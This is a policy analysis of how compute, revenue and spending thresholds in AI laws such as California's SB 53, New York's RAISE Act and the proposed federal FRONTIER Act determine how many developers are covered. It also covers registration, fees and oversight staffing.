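An entity-based trigger avoids some of the counting problems of the EU's rules. Nobody has to decide whether two products are one model or two, because the company regularly reports on everything it is training, storing or offering to users. The regulator can also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee stealing a training method.

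The paper also makes an argument against capability triggers that is relevant to the count. If duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one, whereas a spending test creates no such incentive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That is plausible, because technical progress makes a given training run cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed a fixed compute threshold, but it doesn't make a $1 billion spending threshold easier to reach. Spending thresholds still become outdated when the industry grows. A company that spends $250 million this year and doubles its budget annually will reach $1 billion in two years.

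The definition could also cause problems, because no company register records spending on advanced AI, and a firm such as Google would have to separate it from its other research spending. The SEC had a similar problem with conflict minerals, but this one is small enough that a regulator can phone every company that could plausibly spend $1 billion on AI.

One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few candidates any such trick would be obvious. Their answer is weaker if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They accept that regulating the largest companies would then still be necessary but probably not enough. The California working group had also warned that company-level tests such as headcount could overlook important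 developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California combined the two approaches in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers had raised that figure from $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the aim is to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

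New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first defined a large developer by compute, then adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the changes in the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York and California laws bind only developers. SB 1047 would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, so its drafters would have had three populations to count.

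Applying the full duties only to developers that pass both a compute and a revenue threshold limits how wrong a forecast of their number can be. Suppose a state expects 15 developers to exceed 10^26 operations, ten of them with enough revenue for the full duties. Cheaper chips then allow 15 start-ups to pass the compute threshold, but none has enough revenue for the full duties. The number of covered developers is double the forecast, but the full duties still apply to ten. The start-ups only have to publish short reports and report incidents.

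Revenue is a worse measure than spending for companies that have not yet sold anything. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's largest models and still escape California's heavier duties, whereas a spending test would cover it.

There seems to be no official estimate of how many developers SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If so, the number would be zero, because a large frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. But by public estimates, at least two models, from xAI and Anthropic, had passed the threshold by mid-2025. Whether all five named companies are covered depends on the size of their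 training runs, which they have not published.

California also does not appear to publish how many companies comply. SB 53 creates no register, and each large developer posts its plan on its own website, as Anthropic has done. Anyone who wants a total has to check each company's website, and a company without a plan may be exempt or breaking the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

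### Seven gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and users. It is a useful precedent for entity-based triggers because the Commission has since named the companies it covers, which the Act calls "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper normally has either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

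Commission officials expected roughly 10 to 15 gatekeepers. The Commission designated six in September 2023 and a seventh, Booking, in May 2024. With seven designated, the error ratio is between 0.5 and 0.7. Negotiators raised the two financial thresholds by about 15% after the proposal, which may explain some of the gap.

In absolute terms the forecast was off by three to eight companies, few enough for a regulator to handle. But the count depended on the Commission's judgement as well as company size. Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser all met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission accepted the companies' arguments that these services were not important gateways. Samsung therefore avoided designation altogether, as did the social network X in October 2024 for the same reason. Even with perfect data on turnover and users, a forecaster would have overestimated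 the count by at least two companies.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would use more tiers than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In that version the tiers were:

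| Tier | Trigger | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Risk plan, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous outside assessment |

The financial tests cover the preceding 36 months, so a company could enter the middle tier by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts (Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). That closes one loophole, since a company could otherwise spread the cost of its chips over several years.

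Small drafting changes altered who the bill would cover even before it was introduced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June draft applied a $50 million revenue floor to every frontier developer. In July the floor applied only to the higher tiers. A non-profit laboratory with a very large model and no revenue would have been exempt in June and covered in July.

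Trahan's office gives no estimate of how many developers belong in each tier. This is common for a new bill, because the Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's costs only after a committee approves it. By then the sponsors have normally chosen their thresholds.

Transformer reported in December 2026 that the sponsors' side had revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws, and that two other proposals were competing with it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under either proposal, a low count would do more harm than it does in California, because each unexpected developer would need a team of officials. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer might also have to wait for a team before releasing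 its model.

### Registering developers before regulating them

A two-step rule addresses the SEC's error by requiring a short notification first and setting the heavier duties once the regulator has a count. If the SEC had asked companies for one line about conflict minerals in their 2011 annual reports, it would have had a far better basis for its estimate than the industry codes it used to reach 5,994.

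New York will soon have such a count. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. Registration has opened and is due by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state will publish a list of those that file, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. That list will allow the first real check on guesses such as "five to eight", though an incomplete one, because it leaves out developers with less revenue and any that fail to register.

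Most of New York's other duties, however, begin on the same day, so they do not wait for the count. The Digital Markets Act is closer to a true two-step rule. Companies notify the Commission that they meet the thresholds, the Commission decides whether to designate them, and designated companies have six months to comply.

When notification is free, companies may file unnecessarily, as they did in REACH pre-registration for chemicals they would never sell. New York instead charges large developers a share of the cost of running its oversight office, which California's law does not do, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and the state expects ten developers to split that equally, at $600,000 each. If only six register, each pays $1 million and the office still has its full budget.

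The charge also gives registered companies a reason to report competitors that have not filed, because each new filer reduces their own bill. But it might tempt a developer just above the revenue threshold not to file, as some companies covered by the conflict minerals rule may have done. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 a year. In the example, that is less than the fee, so the penalty alone would not make filing worthwhile. The state would have to rely mainly on the law's ban on operating without a disclosure statement.

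A true two-step rule takes effect later. Waiting a year for a count may be harmless for chemicals that have been on sale since before 1981. It may be riskier in AI, where models went from failing AISI's hardest cyber test to solving it every time within a single generation. A legislature could avoid most of the harm from waiting by starting incident reports and emergency powers immediately and delaying only the duties whose cost depends heavily on the number of companies.

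### Ranges, reviews and spare staff

Publishing a range based on past errors is more honest than publishing a single number. Of the ten error ratios for privacy, minerals and chemicals rules, only four fall between a half and two, and seven fall between a fifth and five. A regulator that expected ten developers and wanted a range wide enough to cover seven of those ten errors would have to publish "2 to 50". That is too wide for a staffing plan, and the ten cases are a poor sample for AI, but it would discourage anyone from building an office that works only if there are ten developers.

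The regulator could make the range more useful by publishing each input behind it. Commenters could then dispute the number of companies able to pay for a large training run, or the share of them that sells in the regulator's market. The Commerce Department published only its final range, zero to 15, so commenters had no inputs to dispute.

Reviews work best when the count can trigger them. California and New York will review their definitions annually, which is frequent for a law. A rule could also require a review within 60 days if registrations exceed twice the estimate or fall below half of it. A false alarm would take a few weeks of officials' time, but relying on yearly reviews alone could leave a badly wrong threshold in place for eleven months.

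Spare staff are harder to arrange, because governments rarely pay specialists to wait for work. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If each developer needs three officials, an office staffed for ten developers will be 15 officials short when five more register. The office could arrange in advance to borrow testers from other agencies, or the legislature could release extra money automatically once registrations pass a set number.

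The FRONTIER Act would move some of the oversight work outside government by requiring each very large developer to hire a licensed private organisation to assess its safety work continuously. The number of assessors could then grow with the number of developers. The weakness is that each developer would choose and pay its own assessor. The bill would require GAO to report to Congress every year on whether these organisations remain independent of the AI industry.
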